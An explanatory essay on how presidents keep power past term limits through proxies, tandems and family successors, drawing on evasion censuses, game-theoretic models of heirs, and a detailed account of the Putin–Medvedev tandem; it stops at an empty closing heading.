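# How leaders keep power past a term limit through proxies, tandems and family successors

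## What a term limit restricts and how leaders keep power without the office

A term limit is a legal cap on how long or how many times one person may hold an executive office. More than a hundred countries have had a presidential term limit at some point since 2000. Prime ministers generally have none, because parliament can replace a prime minister in whom it has lost confidence. *Overstaying Their Welcome* (Grothe and Vaughan, 2026), a report for the democracy watchdog Freedom House, gives the usual reasons for term limits: they keep one leader from accumulating power, help parties alternate in government, and keep elections competitive.

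A term limit restricts who may be president, but it doesn't prevent a former president from directing the government. Some leaders have left office on the legal date, placed an ally, spouse or child in the presidency, and tried to keep directing the government from another post or without one.

### The main forms of term limit

The strictest term limit allows a president one term and bars them from ever returning to office. Guatemala's constitution, which *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) covers, sets this limit with a four-year term.

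Kenya allows two terms in a lifetime. In the Kenya Law Reform Commission's text of Article 142, a person "shall not hold office as President for more than two terms." The US Twenty-Second Amendment instead bars anyone from being *elected* president more than twice, and the law professor Akhil Reed Amar argued in 2008 that a president could exploit that wording. In his scenario, a president could resign during the first term, become vice-president by appointment and later return to the presidency, alternating between the two posts to hold power for up to sixteen years. Kenya's wording leaves less room for this because time in the office counts however the person got there.

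Argentina limits only consecutive terms. A president serves four years, may win one immediate re-election, and must then sit out a term before running again. The limit also applies when a president and vice-president swap posts. Under Article 90 of the Government of Argentina's *Constitución de la Nación Argentina* (2017), a president and vice-president who have succeeded each other count as re-elected, and neither may run for either post until a full term has passed. The article covers only those two posts, so it does not restrict the chief of the cabinet, who runs the country's general administration and is appointed by the president alone.

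Under a limit like Argentina's, a leader who wants to keep ruling needs someone else to hold the presidency for one term. Under one like Kenya's or Guatemala's, the leader can never legally return to the presidency, so any further rule has to be through other people.

### Office and power

Formal office and de facto power usually go together, but not in these cases. Formal office is the post a person holds in law, with the powers the law attaches to it. De facto power is a person's actual ability to decide policy, appointments and the use of force, whatever post they hold. Scholars who count rulers therefore distinguish the nominal leader, who holds the top office, from the effective leader, who rules. Grothe and Vaughan apply this distinction informally when they credit Vladimir Putin with 26 years in office as of July 2026, a total that includes the four years from 2008 when Dmitry Medvedev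 was president of Russia and Putin was prime minister.

A patron is an outgoing leader who chose the successor and tries to keep directing the government. A proxy is an officeholder who exercises the powers of the office on the patron's instructions. A placeholder is a proxy who is expected, by both sides, to hand the office back once the patron may legally return, an arrangement that makes sense only where the limit applies to consecutive terms. In a tandem, patron and successor both hold high office at once and may swap posts, as Putin and Medvedev did. Choosing a successor does not by itself create any of these arrangements. Outgoing presidents often do it, and a managed succession, in which the leader chooses the successor and arranges the handover, can end with the old leader retired and the new one in charge.

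Grothe and Vaughan use another word, castling, for an incumbent's move to a different executive post when the term runs out. The word covers two different arrangements. In Russia, the presidency kept its legal powers when Putin became prime minister, so he needed a cooperative president. In Togo in 2024, the National Assembly replaced the presidential constitution with a parliamentary one, and Faure Gnassingbé moved from the presidency to a new post, president of the Council of Ministers, with sweeping executive authority and no term limit. He needs no proxy because the law gives him that authority directly.

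Many of these leaders freely break other parts of their constitutions, but they go to great trouble over term limits. Versteeg and colleagues have a good explanation, that a term limit is unusually easy to check because anyone can compare the years a president has served with the years allowed. China's government routinely violates the free-speech clause of its constitution and has never amended that clause, yet it amended the term limit in 2018, years before Xi Jinping's second term was due to end. Because the limit only counts years in office, it is also easy to satisfy on paper. Outsiders have to infer whether a new president makes his own decisions, and no court can establish that by counting years.

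### How often leaders try to rule through a successor

Versteeg and colleagues made the fullest count of attempts to get around term limits. They covered the countries that had a presidential term limit at any point after 2000, except some very small ones and a few unusual cases such as Bosnia and Herzegovina, which has three presidents. They listed each year in which an incumbent's last permitted term ran out, which gave 234 expiry dates in 106 countries. The abstract gives the figure as 234 incumbents, which is slightly inaccurate because a leader who stays past one expiry date and reaches another is counted twice. Álvaro Uribe of Colombia, for example, is counted for 2006, when he amended the constitution and stayed, and for 2010, when he tried to extend his time again and failed.

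The survey then used news reports and the secondary literature to record, in a memo for each country, whether the leader tried to stay, how, and with what result. A formal step such as an amendment bill or a court case was enough to count as an attempt. Without a formal step, the survey looked for concrete steps by the president and some public unrest over them. Jokes and passing remarks did not count. The survey stops in August 2018 and leaves out leaders whose terms had not expired by then, including Xi.

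They found sixty attempts, forty of them successful, and none in which the president simply ignored the constitution. They report that about a third of the incumbents who reached the end of their term tried to stay, and about half did outside the strongest democracies. But sixty is only 26 percent of the 234 incumbents, and Dixon and Landau, two constitutional scholars who draw on the same study, put the rate at roughly 25 percent. The one-third figure implies a base of about 180, so perhaps some fifty of the 234 never reached the end of their term because of death, resignation or a coup.

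In most of the sixty attempts, the leader tried to stay in office. Forty used a constitutional amendment, and about 60 percent of those succeeded. Six presidents relied on the courts to interpret the limit away, and *The Threat to Latin American Term Limits* (2025) describes this route in Bolivia, El Salvador, Honduras and Nicaragua. Five oversaw a new constitution and argued that it reset their term count, and three postponed the election. In the fifth route, which Versteeg and colleagues call the faithful-agent strategy, the leader gives up the office and installs a successor he expects to control.

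Their opening example is Kenya in 2002. Daniel arap Moi had been president since 1978, and the term limit that took effect in 1992 barred him from running again. He first tried to delay the election until the country had a new constitution, but leaders of his own party, KANU, refused. He was too unpopular to get the limit amended. So he picked Uhuru Kenyatta, the son of a former president, to succeed him. Kenyatta was in his early forties, had little political experience and, in Moi's view, could "be guided." The senior KANU politicians whom Moi had passed over left the party and joined the opposition behind Mwai Kibaki. Kibaki won the presidency, and his coalition won a majority in parliament.

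Because so many presidents back a successor, the paper counts an endorsement as evasion only if people in the country widely regard the successor as pliable. It gives inexperience and a close family tie to the president as examples of what might create that impression.

That rule is workable for people coding from newspapers. It relies on what the public believed about the successor, but the public can be wrong about whether the patron will control him in office. The data leave out a patron who picks a respected senior ally and then runs the government through private telephone calls, whether or not the arrangement lasts. They also include a president who picks an inexperienced protégé, if enough people think the protégé is a puppet, even when the president only wanted to retire. It is hard to say whether the rule raises or lowers the measured success rate, because it misses both successful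 and failed cases of hidden control.

### Checking the numbers

According to the paper's section on the strategy, leaders have attempted it five times since 2000 and succeeded twice. The results table lists six attempts with a 33 percent success rate, which matches the two-thirds failure rate given in the introduction. With six, the attempts by all routes add up to sixty and the successes to forty, as they should, but the paper describes only five cases, in Kenya, Russia, Azerbaijan, Zimbabwe and Guatemala. Either way, two attempts succeeded and three or four failed.

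The strategy's share of all attempts is simply wrong in print. The table has it at 15 percent, and so does a magazine version of the findings, Defense One's *The World Is Experiencing a New Form of Autocracy*. But six out of sixty is 10 percent, and five out of sixty is about 8. Even adding the one case in which a president used a faithful agent as a secondary strategy gets only to 12. (The percentages in that column of the table sum to 106.)

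One of the two successes, Azerbaijan, barely qualifies. Ilham Aliyev took over the presidency from his father Heydar on October 31, 2003, when Heydar was already very ill, and Heydar died in mid-December. Versteeg and colleagues code the case as a success, though they concede that Heydar probably exercised no control in those six weeks because he was undergoing treatment in the United States. The family kept the presidency, but nobody governed Azerbaijan through a proxy for any length of time, so Russia is the only clear success in the census.

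The faithful-agent strategy has the worst record of the five on any of these counts, but this is weak evidence that the strategy itself is worse. Six attempts drawn at random from the sixty would include two or fewer successes about 9 percent of the time, so luck could explain the result. Luck becomes a less likely explanation if Azerbaijan is recoded as a failure, since a random draw would include one success or none about 2 percent of the time. The record may also depend on which presidents choose this strategy. Moi fell back on it because he was too weak to get an amendment, whereas Putin was highly popular when he endorsed Medvedev. If presidents in trouble are the ones who resort to proxies, part of the failure rate reflects their weakness and would have occurred with any other strategy.

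The 2020 census remains the one to use for attempts to rule through a successor, because more recent counts measure something else. Grothe and Vaughan find at least 36 countries whose current head of state changed the term-limit rules or benefited from a change. They describe leaders who control a figurehead replacement but give no number for them, and such leaders have no obvious place in a count of heads of state. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Term Limit Evasions and Coups in Africa* (2024) lists 14 African countries whose leaders are past their second term after evading a limit, so it also counts leaders who kept the office. Sert, Batista and colleagues, in *Undermining Democracy*, use a larger dataset of 428 presidential terms in 67 African and Latin American countries between 1988 and 2023, but the methods they name are court rulings, legislative changes and referendums.

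The paper attributes the strategy's poor record to a principal–agent problem, the difficulty one person (the principal) has in controlling another who acts on their behalf (the agent). Nothing guarantees that the successor will stay loyal once in office. This explanation is plausible, but the failures the paper describes happened before the chosen successor had taken office and could disobey. Kenyatta lost his election. In Zimbabwe, Robert Mugabe's party turned on him when he chose his wife Grace to follow him, and she never became president. In Guatemala, the Supreme Court barred Sandra Torres, the wife of President Álvaro Colom, from running.

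## Why a successor obeys or defects

A patron needs a successor who is strong enough to win and hold the presidency but too weak to govern without the patron's support. These requirements conflict because the allies who protect a president from his rivals can also protect him from his patron. Most of the theory concerns kings and dictators who named an heir while they still ruled, so it needs some adjustment to fit a president whose term has run out.

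### A principal who cannot fire the agent

In any principal–agent problem, the agent has his own aims and the principal sees only part of what the agent does. An employer can inspect the work, pay for results and, if that fails, fire the employee. A patron who has left the presidency, however, cannot dismiss his successor, and no court will enforce the successor's private promise to take instructions. The new president can also legally dismiss the patron's allies.

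Even a successor without much ambition has reason to build a following. Li, Yu and Zhang (2015), in *Successor's Dillemma*, quote the political scientist Lowell Dittmer, who pointed out in 1978 that a favourite with no separate base will fall when his patron does. So the favourite looks for one, and the patron takes this as betrayal. In the paper's model, ruler and heir divide a single body of supporters. The heir needs his share to hold off rivals after the ruler dies, but he can also use it to rebel against the ruler. The ruler therefore cannot strengthen the heir against future rivals without also making him more able to rebel.

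Li and colleagues conclude that a ruler will name a successor only while he can remove that person, and they report support for this in data on 169 long-serving dictators between 1875 and 2011. A president at a term limit has to back someone by a fixed date, whether or not he can remove that person, and he loses his legal power over his successor at the handover.

### The crown prince problem

In 1952, the political scientist John Herz called the danger of naming an heir the crown prince problem. The heir will take power once the ruler is gone, so he has a motive to remove the ruler early, and his status attracts the allies he would need to do it. In *Delivering Stability*, Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) compare this with the danger of having no heir, which they call the coordination problem. Without one, the ruler's supporters can't count on anyone to reward their loyalty after his death. They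 start preparing for the fight over the succession, and some may start it early with a coup.

The economist Gordon Tullock proposed in 1987 that a king could make himself more secure by naming his eldest son as heir, because everyone would know who comes next and a son is usually young enough to wait. Kokkonen and Sundell tested this on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800, and found that monarchs lost their thrones less often in states where the eldest son inherited.

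In *Coup Risk and Designated Successors in Autocracies*, Sharman (2023) doubts that successors make modern autocrats safe, because rulers who are already safe may be the ones who can risk having a successor. Sharman estimated the risk of a coup for 2,400 country-years in 103 countries and found that autocracies were less likely to have a vice-president when that risk was high. This contradicts the view that threatened rulers name an heir so that plotters would have to defeat the heir as well.

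Sharman adds that once a leader names a successor, every other ambitious person in the inner circle knows they have lost. The KANU politicians who abandoned Moi in 2002 fit this well. For decades, Mexico's presidents reduced the risk of such defections by keeping three or four ministers apparently in the running and telling the ruling party their choice as late as possible, which left the losers little time to organise.

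### How delegation can make an heir strike early

Zhou (2021), in *Last step to the throne*, turns the crown prince problem into a game with two players, a ruler and a candidate for heir. The candidate starts with some amount of power, S, between 0 and 1, measured against the ruler's. The game is divided into periods, and each has four stages:

1. If there is no heir, the ruler decides whether to name the candidate. Chance then decides whether the ruler dies, which becomes likelier with every period. If the ruler dies without an heir, the game ends in chaos. If there is an heir, he takes the throne with probability S plus a fixed bonus, which stands for any law or custom that protects the succession.
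2. If the ruler lives, the heir chooses how hard to build up his power. Low effort adds a small amount for certain, because elites gather around a named heir whether or not he courts them. High effort may add more.
3. Both players see the heir's new S. He can challenge the ruler, and he wins with probability S.
4. If he has stayed loyal, the ruler decides whether to strip him of the title. If the ruler leaves him in place, a new period begins.

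In Zhou's model, the throne is worth R to the heir, who loses b if he fails to take it or loses the title. It is reasonable to treat this loss as severe, since 21 of 27 Chinese crown princes who lost the title after 221 BC were executed. The ruler earns an income in each period, gains extra if the heir succeeds her peacefully, and loses b if he overthrows her.

A challenge is therefore worth S × R − (1 − S) × b to the heir on average, and this rises with S. The more power the ruler lets him gather, the more he can expect from striking early. But delegation also makes the ruler nervous, and in each period she will strip him of the title if S exceeds a certain level. An heir past that level is sure to lose b if he waits, so a challenge with any chance of success is better for him than loyalty. Zhou's main point is that fear on both sides can cause the fight even if the heir isn't greedy, and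 that he may strike before he is strong enough to expect to win.

The relationship has up to three phases. At first the heir is too weak to worry the ruler, and he builds up power as fast as he can. Later he keeps a low profile to avoid alarming her, until his power comes close to the level at which a fight is likely and he starts building again. Near the end of her life the ruler has little reason to remove him, since the regime might collapse without an heir. Conflict is likeliest in the middle, particularly if the ruler stays healthy for a long time. (The paper contradicts itself on when the heir would strike before reaching the ruler's limit. Its discussion puts this in later periods and its formal proposition in earlier ones.)

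Zhou's Chinese figures are consistent with the model, though the number of cases is small. Heirs and emperors came into conflict in 4 of 46 cases (8.7 percent) where the heir was the son of an empress and custom protected his claim, compared with 20.1 percent for other heirs. The rate reached 30 percent for crown princes who were easy to replace because they had more than ten brothers.

A patron at a term limit differs from Zhou's ruler, mostly to the patron's disadvantage. The heir in the model gains power gradually, but a new president receives the legal powers of the office in a day, just as the patron loses most of his ability to make the move in stage four. The model's final phase is calm only if the ruler wants the heir to take over. A patron who expects a placeholder to give the office back never wants the placeholder to keep it, so their interests may diverge further as the return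 date approaches.

### Why officials follow whoever they expect to rule next

Zhou's model represents power only as a number, S. *25 Years After the USSR* (Hale 2016), a study of politics in the former Soviet republics, helps explain where such power comes from. In what Hale calls patronal politics, people pursue their political and economic aims mainly by rewarding and punishing people they know, and much less through laws or shared beliefs. The main competitors are networks of acquaintances that stretch across ministries, companies and parties.

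These networks can't rely on courts to protect them if they lose, so each one badly needs to be on the winning side. They all have to choose at once, and each network's choice changes the odds for the rest. An official does best to obey the president if he expects everyone else to obey, but staying loyal becomes dangerous if he expects the others to leave. People therefore obey a leader largely because they expect him to still be able to punish them later.

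The presidency usually determines which network dominates, since only one can hold it and everybody can see which one does. *Russian Patronal Politics Beyond Putin* (Hale 2017) describes the result as a single pyramid, with the main networks arranged under one patron. When a succession approaches, the networks start competing over it, and the pyramid can split.

As Boris Yeltsin's time ran out, many of the governors who had delivered his re-election in 1996 backed Yevgeny Primakov, even though Yeltsin had fired Primakov as prime minister and Primakov wanted some of Yeltsin's allies prosecuted. In Ukraine in 2004, businesses that had supported Leonid Kuchma five years earlier switched to his most popular opponent. Both examples come from *Interpreting the Color Revolutions and Prospects for Post-Soviet Democratization* (Hale 2005).

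Naming an heir does not necessarily stop this. The heir comes from one group, and the others have reason to fear that he will take their assets or jail them. They may not be able to rely on his assurances. Hale notes that Putin eventually turned on some of the networks that had helped him rise.

A departing president isn't always a lame duck. Putin was healthy and very popular in 2007, and polls found that a large share of Russians would vote for whomever he endorsed. According to Hale, Russia's elite networks therefore had little reason to mobilise the public against him, and fought over his choice of successor instead.

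A new president also needs time to bring the networks into line. In *Timing is everything*, Hale (2018) found that much of the variation in how closed post-Soviet political systems were between 1992 and 2016 reflected how much time the president had had to do this. This suggests that a proxy is easiest to control in the first months, although the evidence comes from one region with weak courts. Where judges and parties protect the losers, officials can worry less about who will rule next.

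### Why a date of return helps the patron

The exact form of the term limit matters because it shapes officials' expectations. If the patron may legally run again after sitting out one term, officials have to consider what he will do to them when he returns. The successor becomes the lame duck because everyone knows when he is supposed to leave. Versteeg and colleagues count this right to return and Medvedev's loyalty as the two advantages that Putin had in 2008 and few other leaders could copy.

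A patron who is banned for life can't return to the presidency, so he can punish defectors only with the influence he has now. Officials expect that influence to shrink as his successor appoints new people. Each would rather change sides early, while the successor still needs supporters, than be among the last to leave.

A planned return date keeps a successor obedient only if people believe the patron will come back. The patron has to stay healthy and popular enough to win, and the successor may control courts that could disqualify his patron. The successor also has to act before that date if he wants to keep the presidency.

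### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the choice. Suppose the office is worth 10 to a successor who controls it himself. If he obeys, his patron's demands leave him with 4. If he defects, he gets the full 10 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Defection is worth 10p on average, so defecting is the better choice when p exceeds 0.4.

Suppose also that ten posts, including interior minister and commander of the capital's garrison, would decide a confrontation, and that the patron's appointees hold all ten at the handover. If the patron keeps no other leverage, p starts at 0.25 and rises by 0.05 each time the successor replaces one of these appointees. After three replacements, p is 0.40, and the successor does equally well by obeying or defecting. A fourth raises p to 0.45, which makes defecting the better choice.

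The patron can lower p. Suppose that leading the ruling party lowers it by 0.05, having a legal right to return to office by another 0.05, and heading the security services by 0.10.

| What the patron keeps | p at the handover | Defection first pays after |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but his appointees | 0.25 | 4 replacements |
| Party post | 0.20 | 5 replacements |
| Right to return | 0.20 | 5 replacements |
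| Security post | 0.15 | 6 replacements |
| All three | 0.05 | 8 replacements |

With these numbers, even a patron who keeps all three can only delay the successor's defection. Ten replacements would bring p to 0.55, so the patron also needs a way to block them.

The threshold of 0.4 can move too. If a failed defection means prison, and prison is worth −5, p has to exceed 0.6 before the successor should defect. The patron gets the same result by making obedience worth 6, perhaps by promising a good post afterwards. But threats can backfire. A successor who sees an even chance that the patron will remove him however well he behaves can expect only 2 from obedience, so he should defect once p passes 0.2. This is the fear in Zhou's model. Unless the patron offers the successor something attractive to do next, a right to return can have a similar effect, because the successor is sure to lose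 the office.

### What the patron keeps and what the office brings

A patron may keep some or all of these levers:

- Party nominations: whoever controls them decides who runs for parliament, and perhaps whether the president can run again.
- The security services: Sharman considers control of them and of the military the most important part of an autocrat's power, because a coup needs their cooperation.
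- Appointments: officials who owe the patron their jobs can warn him of the president's plans or drag their feet over orders.
- Money: a private fortune or friendly companies can pay for campaigns and for loyalty after the patron has lost the state budget.
- Kinship: a relative shares in the family's fortunes, and a son or daughter may be content to wait for the patron's death.
- Compromising files: these make a failed defection more costly for the successor, and for any official who thinks of joining him.

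The office gives the successor a different set:

- Dismissal: he can replace the patron's people, within whatever limits the law sets.
- Prosecution: Hale describes presidents who had business leaders charged with tax evasion or revoked their companies' licences.
- Command: soldiers and police have a legal duty to follow his orders.
- The budget: he can reward regions and companies that support him and starve those that don't.

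Several of the patron's means of control depend on officials the president can dismiss. In Hale's account, government security agencies collect the compromising files, so a president who appoints a new agency chief may gain a file on his patron. A party post or a private fortune is harder to take away, although prosecutors can threaten both. Early on, a president may have less power in practice than the constitution gives him. He can order the interior minister's dismissal on his first day, but the order does little if the ministry's guards expect the patron to win and won't let the new minister in.

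## Swapping offices: Putin and Medvedev, 2008–2012

Dmitry Medvedev had more power in law than in practice throughout his presidency of Russia, from May 2008 to May 2012. He could legally dismiss his prime minister, Vladimir Putin, but never did, and at the end of the term the two men exchanged offices. Observers still disagree about whether Medvedev was keeping the presidency for Putin from the start or wanted to stay but failed.

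### How Putin left the presidency

Russia's 1993 constitution gave the president a four-year term. Article 81(3), in the translation on Bucknell University's *The Presidency*, barred anyone from holding the office "for more than two terms in succession." Putin won the elections of 2000 and 2004, so he had to step down in 2008 but could run again in 2012.

Putin could probably have had the constitution's term limit changed. In December 2007 United Russia, which supported him, won enough seats in the Duma, the lower house of parliament, to pass constitutional amendments. In 2018 he said he had stepped down as president because the constitution did not allow him a third consecutive term (Sputnik, *Putin Says Adheres to Constitution, No More Than Two Presidential Terms*, 2018). *In Putin's Shadow* (Rogoża, 2011), a study for the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, adds that the ruling group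 wanted to preserve its democratic legitimacy.

The two main contenders to succeed Putin were both first deputy prime ministers. Sergei Ivanov was a KGB veteran and former defence minister. Medvedev was a 42-year-old lawyer who had worked under Putin in the St Petersburg city hall in the early 1990s, run Putin's first presidential campaign and served as his chief of staff. On 10 December 2007 the leaders of four parties went to the Kremlin to propose Medvedev, and Putin told them he agreed. An analyst quoted in RFE/RL's *Putin Declares Medvedev His Preferred Successor* thought Putin had picked Medvedev partly because he was too colourless to outshine him. Rogoża stresses Medvedev's long record of loyalty and lack of obvious ambition, and mentions press speculation that the elite held compromising information about him.

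The next day Medvedev went on television and asked Putin to be his prime minister. According to The Moscow Times' *Medvedev Offers Putin a New Job*, Putin had already said he would take the post only if United Russia won a crushing victory and the president was someone he could work with. The political analyst Tatyana Stanovaya told the newspaper that as prime minister Putin could retire quietly if Medvedev grew strong enough and followed his course, or come back if he preferred. Putin would also become acting president if Medvedev resigned.

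Medvedev won the March 2008 election with 70.3 percent of the vote. In April, United Russia created the post of chairman for Putin, who accepted it without joining the party. Vyacheslav Nikonov, a consultant close to the Kremlin, pointed out in The Irish Times' *Putin agrees to chair Russia's dominant party* that this gave Putin power over the party without giving it any power over him.

### The president's legal powers and Putin's resources

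Legally, Medvedev clearly outranked Putin. He directed foreign and security policy and could dismiss the cabinet and dissolve parliament, which Baturo and Mikhaylov list as his main powers in *Reading The Tea Leaves*, a study of how regional governors' speeches followed one leader or the other. A critic of Putin quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Putin to become United Russia chief, cementing hold on power* argued that everything would depend on Medvedev's goodwill, since he could easily fire the prime minister.

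Medvedev could legally dismiss Putin easily, but replacing him would have been harder. As DW reported in April 2008, the president needed parliament's approval for a new prime minister, and Putin's party, United Russia, held 315 of the Duma's 450 seats. If the Duma rejected his candidate three times, Article 111 of the constitution allowed Medvedev to appoint the candidate anyway and dissolve the Duma. He would then have faced an election against United Russia, led by the country's most popular politician. The party also controlled most regional legislatures, which could reject the president's nominees for governor, as The Moscow Times' *Putin to Lead but Will Not Join Party* noted.

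| What the president could do in law | What stood in the way, or what happened |
|---|---|
| Dismiss the government | Putin's party controlled the vote on a new prime minister |
| Dissolve the Duma | Medvedev had no party of his own for the election that would follow |
| Veto laws | Medvedev vetoed limits on demonstrations in November 2010, then signed a nearly identical law |
| Nominate governors | Putin's party could reject them in most regions |
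| Direct foreign and security policy | Putin had chosen the officials who carried it out |

Putin's second resource was the officials who owed him their posts. Rogoża writes that after the election, Putin filled the institutions around the new president with people he trusted. Sergei Naryshkin became head of the Presidential Administration, the president's staff. Alexander Bortnikov took over the Federal Security Service, the main domestic intelligence agency, and Nikolai Patrushev became secretary of the Security Council. The foreign and interior ministers, who answered to the president, stayed on from Putin's presidency. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Who is really running Russia?*, Olga Kryshtanovskaya, a sociologist who studies the Russian elite, called Medvedev "a general with no army" and estimated that Putin's people held 85 percent of the key posts.

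That figure depends on who counts as one of Putin's people. Medvedev ran the Presidential Administration from 2003 to 2005 and had considerable influence over appointments then, so many of these officials had worked for both men. But few of them owed their careers mainly to Medvedev. Rogoża finds that as president he managed to place only a few associates, in minor posts on his own staff.

Putin's third resource was his right to run again in 2012. Late in 2008, parliament passed an amendment, proposed by Medvedev, that lengthened the presidential term from four years to six and the Duma's from four to five. The longer presidential term would begin with the next presidential election, and the limit of two consecutive terms stayed. Putin could now return in 2012 and serve two six-year terms, until 2024. *Medvedev the Phony* (Shevtsova and Kramer 2012) treats the change as a service to Putin.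 The amendment is consistent with that reading, but Medvedev would also have had the longer term if he had won again in 2012.

### How policy was made with Putin as prime minister

Becoming prime minister gave Putin control of the offices that drafted most laws. Fortescue (2011), in *Russia’s Policy Process and the Prospects of Tandemocracy*, argues that Putin had found lawmaking frustrating as president. He could make only limited use of decrees, so he depended on the cabinet to prepare bills. He was also reluctant to appoint strong prime ministers, and weak ones couldn't settle disputes between ministries.

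Every interested ministry had to sign a draft, and any of them could hold it up. Putin changed the rules so that a draft could go forward without full agreement, with a "table of disagreements" listing the objections. A deputy prime minister then called the ministries together and settled the dispute. Putin also gave each deputy a broad area of policy instead of a set of agencies, to make the deputy less likely to become the agencies' advocate.

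Medvedev could partly bypass this process. The president's share of the bills that became law rose from 11.1 to 15.2 percent in the first half of 2010. He also issued many directives, which are written orders to officials. The Kremlin issued 1,354 in 2008 and 1,753 in 2009.

Many of Medvedev's directives achieved little. He called for the abolition of the state corporations, huge state-owned holdings that Putin had set up, but three years later only one of the eight had become an ordinary joint-stock company. In 2010 Konstantin Chuichenko, the aide who monitored the directives, reported that officials now completed one in five on time, which he presented as an improvement.

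Officials ignored Putin's orders as well as Medvedev's. *The Russian Vertikal* (Monaghan 2011), a paper for the London institute Chatham House, gives several examples. During a power cut in the Moscow region over the new year of 2011, Putin ordered the regional governor and the energy minister to go to the affected area, but neither went, according to the columnist Yulia Latynina. A group of Russian shareholders also blocked an Arctic oil deal between BP and the state company Rosneft that Putin had endorsed. Medvedev's unexecuted orders are therefore much better evidence of how badly the Russian bureaucracy worked than of his standing relative to Putin.

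Control over valuable assets is better evidence of who held power. Foreign companies went to Putin with their large investments: the French oil company Total signed a gas agreement at his residence in March 2011, and ExxonMobil signed one with Rosneft in his presence that August. Medvedev had to sign a decree in 2008 listing the assets of Rostekhnologii, one of the state corporations he wanted to abolish.

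Several observers describe a "dual-key" system in which both men had to agree on senior appointments and major policies. World Politics Review reported that Putin had the Duma give the prime minister new authority in foreign and defence policy. The dual-key system constrained both men, but if they disagreed, Putin could appeal to the party and to officials he had appointed, while Medvedev mostly had the powers of his office.

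### Who decided in practice

The war with Georgia began in August 2008, three months after the handover. Medvedev was commander-in-chief, but Putin flew to a point just north of the fighting to raise morale and give orders, according to VOA (2009). The prime minister had no obvious legal role there, so the trip is good evidence that Putin's authority extended beyond his post. We can infer little from it about who would have won a dispute, because there is no sign that the two men had one. Medvedev took an aggressive line throughout, and Rogoża calls him a hawk.

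The financial crisis that followed fell within the prime minister's normal responsibilities. Putin's deputies ran most of the response, and Fortescue thinks they did it fairly well. Medvedev chaired some meetings, generally without competing with Putin. But in early 2009 he joined the attacks on the finance minister, Alexei Kudrin, who was blocking requests for emergency money. Medvedev wanted to lower value-added tax, a favourite proposal of people who wanted to make the economy less dependent on oil and gas. In late May he gave up and openly said that the finance officials had won.

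In this case Medvedev wanted something specific and didn't get it. Kudrin was Putin's ally, so the episode fits the view that Putin had the last word on the economy. But Kudrin could also hold out against Putin. In November 2010 Putin complained to him twice that approving spending programmes had become too bureaucratic. Kudrin defended the slow procedure, and Putin ended the discussion with "OK".

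Medvedev had more influence over the governors. He replaced or reappointed more than half of them during his term, and Monaghan estimated that he had removed about a third by mid-2011. Baturo and Mikhaylov believe he had considerable freedom in these choices, and he often overrode the reservations of the Kremlin's regional envoys. Yet at least in his first year, the head of his administration asked Putin to confirm the list of candidates before showing it to Medvedev. Governors understood this arrangement, and when Sergei Darkin, governor of Primorye in the far east, feared dismissal, he appealed to both men.

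In September 2010 Medvedev dismissed Yuri Luzhkov, who had run Moscow for almost twenty years. Luzhkov had led the opposition to the Kremlin in 1999 and had never been close to Putin, but many commentators saw the dismissal as an attack on a Putin ally. Some observers thought instead that Medvedev had removed him on Putin's behalf.

The choice of the next mayor is equally hard to interpret. Rogoża describes Sergei Sobyanin as a close associate of Putin's and concludes that Medvedev couldn't appoint his own man. Monaghan points out that Sobyanin had also run Medvedev's 2008 election campaign and served as deputy chairman of his modernisation commission. Sobyanin was probably acceptable to both men, which is what a dual-key system would produce. The episode shows that Medvedev could remove a powerful official when Putin didn't object, but not whether he could have done so against Putin's wishes.

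Libya is the best evidence that Medvedev acted independently of Putin. In March 2011 Russia abstained from the UN Security Council vote to authorise force there, allowing the resolution to pass. Moscow had usually vetoed such measures, and several Russian companies close to the ruling group had business in Libya. Putin publicly criticised the resolution and likened the intervention to a crusade, language that Medvedev called "unacceptable."

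Monaghan suggests that the two men may simply have been addressing different audiences, since many Russians opposed the intervention and Western governments supported it. That could explain the quarrel, but Russia still abstained. The president had clear legal authority on this question, and policy followed Medvedev's view despite Putin's objection. Medvedev did not show the same independence over the economy or the choice of the next president.

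### What Russians believed

The Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, asked 1,600 people in late April 2009 who held the most power. Thirty percent named Putin, 12 percent named Medvedev, and 48 percent said the two shared power equally, according to The Moscow Times' *Over Half of Russians Slam State's Direction*. The margin of error was 3.4 percentage points. In a Levada poll that February, 34 percent had named Putin and 12 percent Medvedev, according to WPS's *Putin the Boss*. Before the handover, 23 percent had expected Medvedev to take charge.

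Pew Research Center (2009) found a much larger gap the same year. Fifty-eight percent of respondents thought Putin had more power, 16 percent thought Medvedev did, and only 23 percent said the two men shared it. The wording probably explains much of the difference. Pew's respondents had to volunteer that the two shared power, while Levada seems to have offered that answer as a choice.

The answers to Levada's other questions also depended heavily on the wording. In May 2009, 68 percent of Russians thought Putin controlled Medvedev. Since 48 percent had just called the two equals, a fair number of people apparently believed both. A year later, the share who thought Putin controlled Medvedev had fallen to 44 percent, and the share who considered Medvedev independent had risen from 19 to 42 percent, according to The Moscow Times' *Medvedev Independent but Loyal, Poll Says*. But in October 2010,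 84 percent told Levada that Putin had kept his influence since leaving the presidency, according to Reuters' *Poll*.

These answers show that few Russians ever thought Medvedev was in charge, but they can't establish who made the decisions.

### The swap

Through the spring of 2011, Putin and Medvedev refused to say which of them would run for president. In April Medvedev told Chinese journalists that he might seek a second term and that a decision would come very soon. Putin said the next day that it was too early to send signals, because if they did, half of the president's administration and more than half of the government would stop working in anticipation of a change.

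Putin and Medvedev revealed which of them would run for president on 24 September 2011, at a United Russia congress in Moscow. Putin spoke first and proposed that Medvedev lead the party's list in the December Duma elections. Medvedev accepted and proposed Putin for president. Putin then said that Medvedev could head the next government. Delegates approved the party list by 582 votes to one. *With a Hug, Putin Launches Kremlin Bid*, in The Moscow Times, reports that Putin drew a laugh by asking where the one dissenter was. Russians called the exchange a *rokirovka* (castling, as in chess). Gleb Pavlovsky, a political consultant whom the Kremlin had dropped that spring, complained that the presidency of a nuclear power had changed hands "through a private deal."

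Kudrin said he would not serve in a government under Medvedev, and on 26 September Medvedev forced him out. OSW's *Putin back to the Kremlin* (2011) noted that Putin had agreed even to this dismissal.

Putin won the presidential election in March 2012 with more than 63 percent of the official vote and took office on 7 May. Medvedev became prime minister and later took over the party. OSW had predicted that decision-making would move back to the Presidential Administration and the cabinet would go back to carrying out the Kremlin's strategy. If that was right, decision-making moved with Putin both times he changed office.

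### Placeholder, junior partner or member of a team

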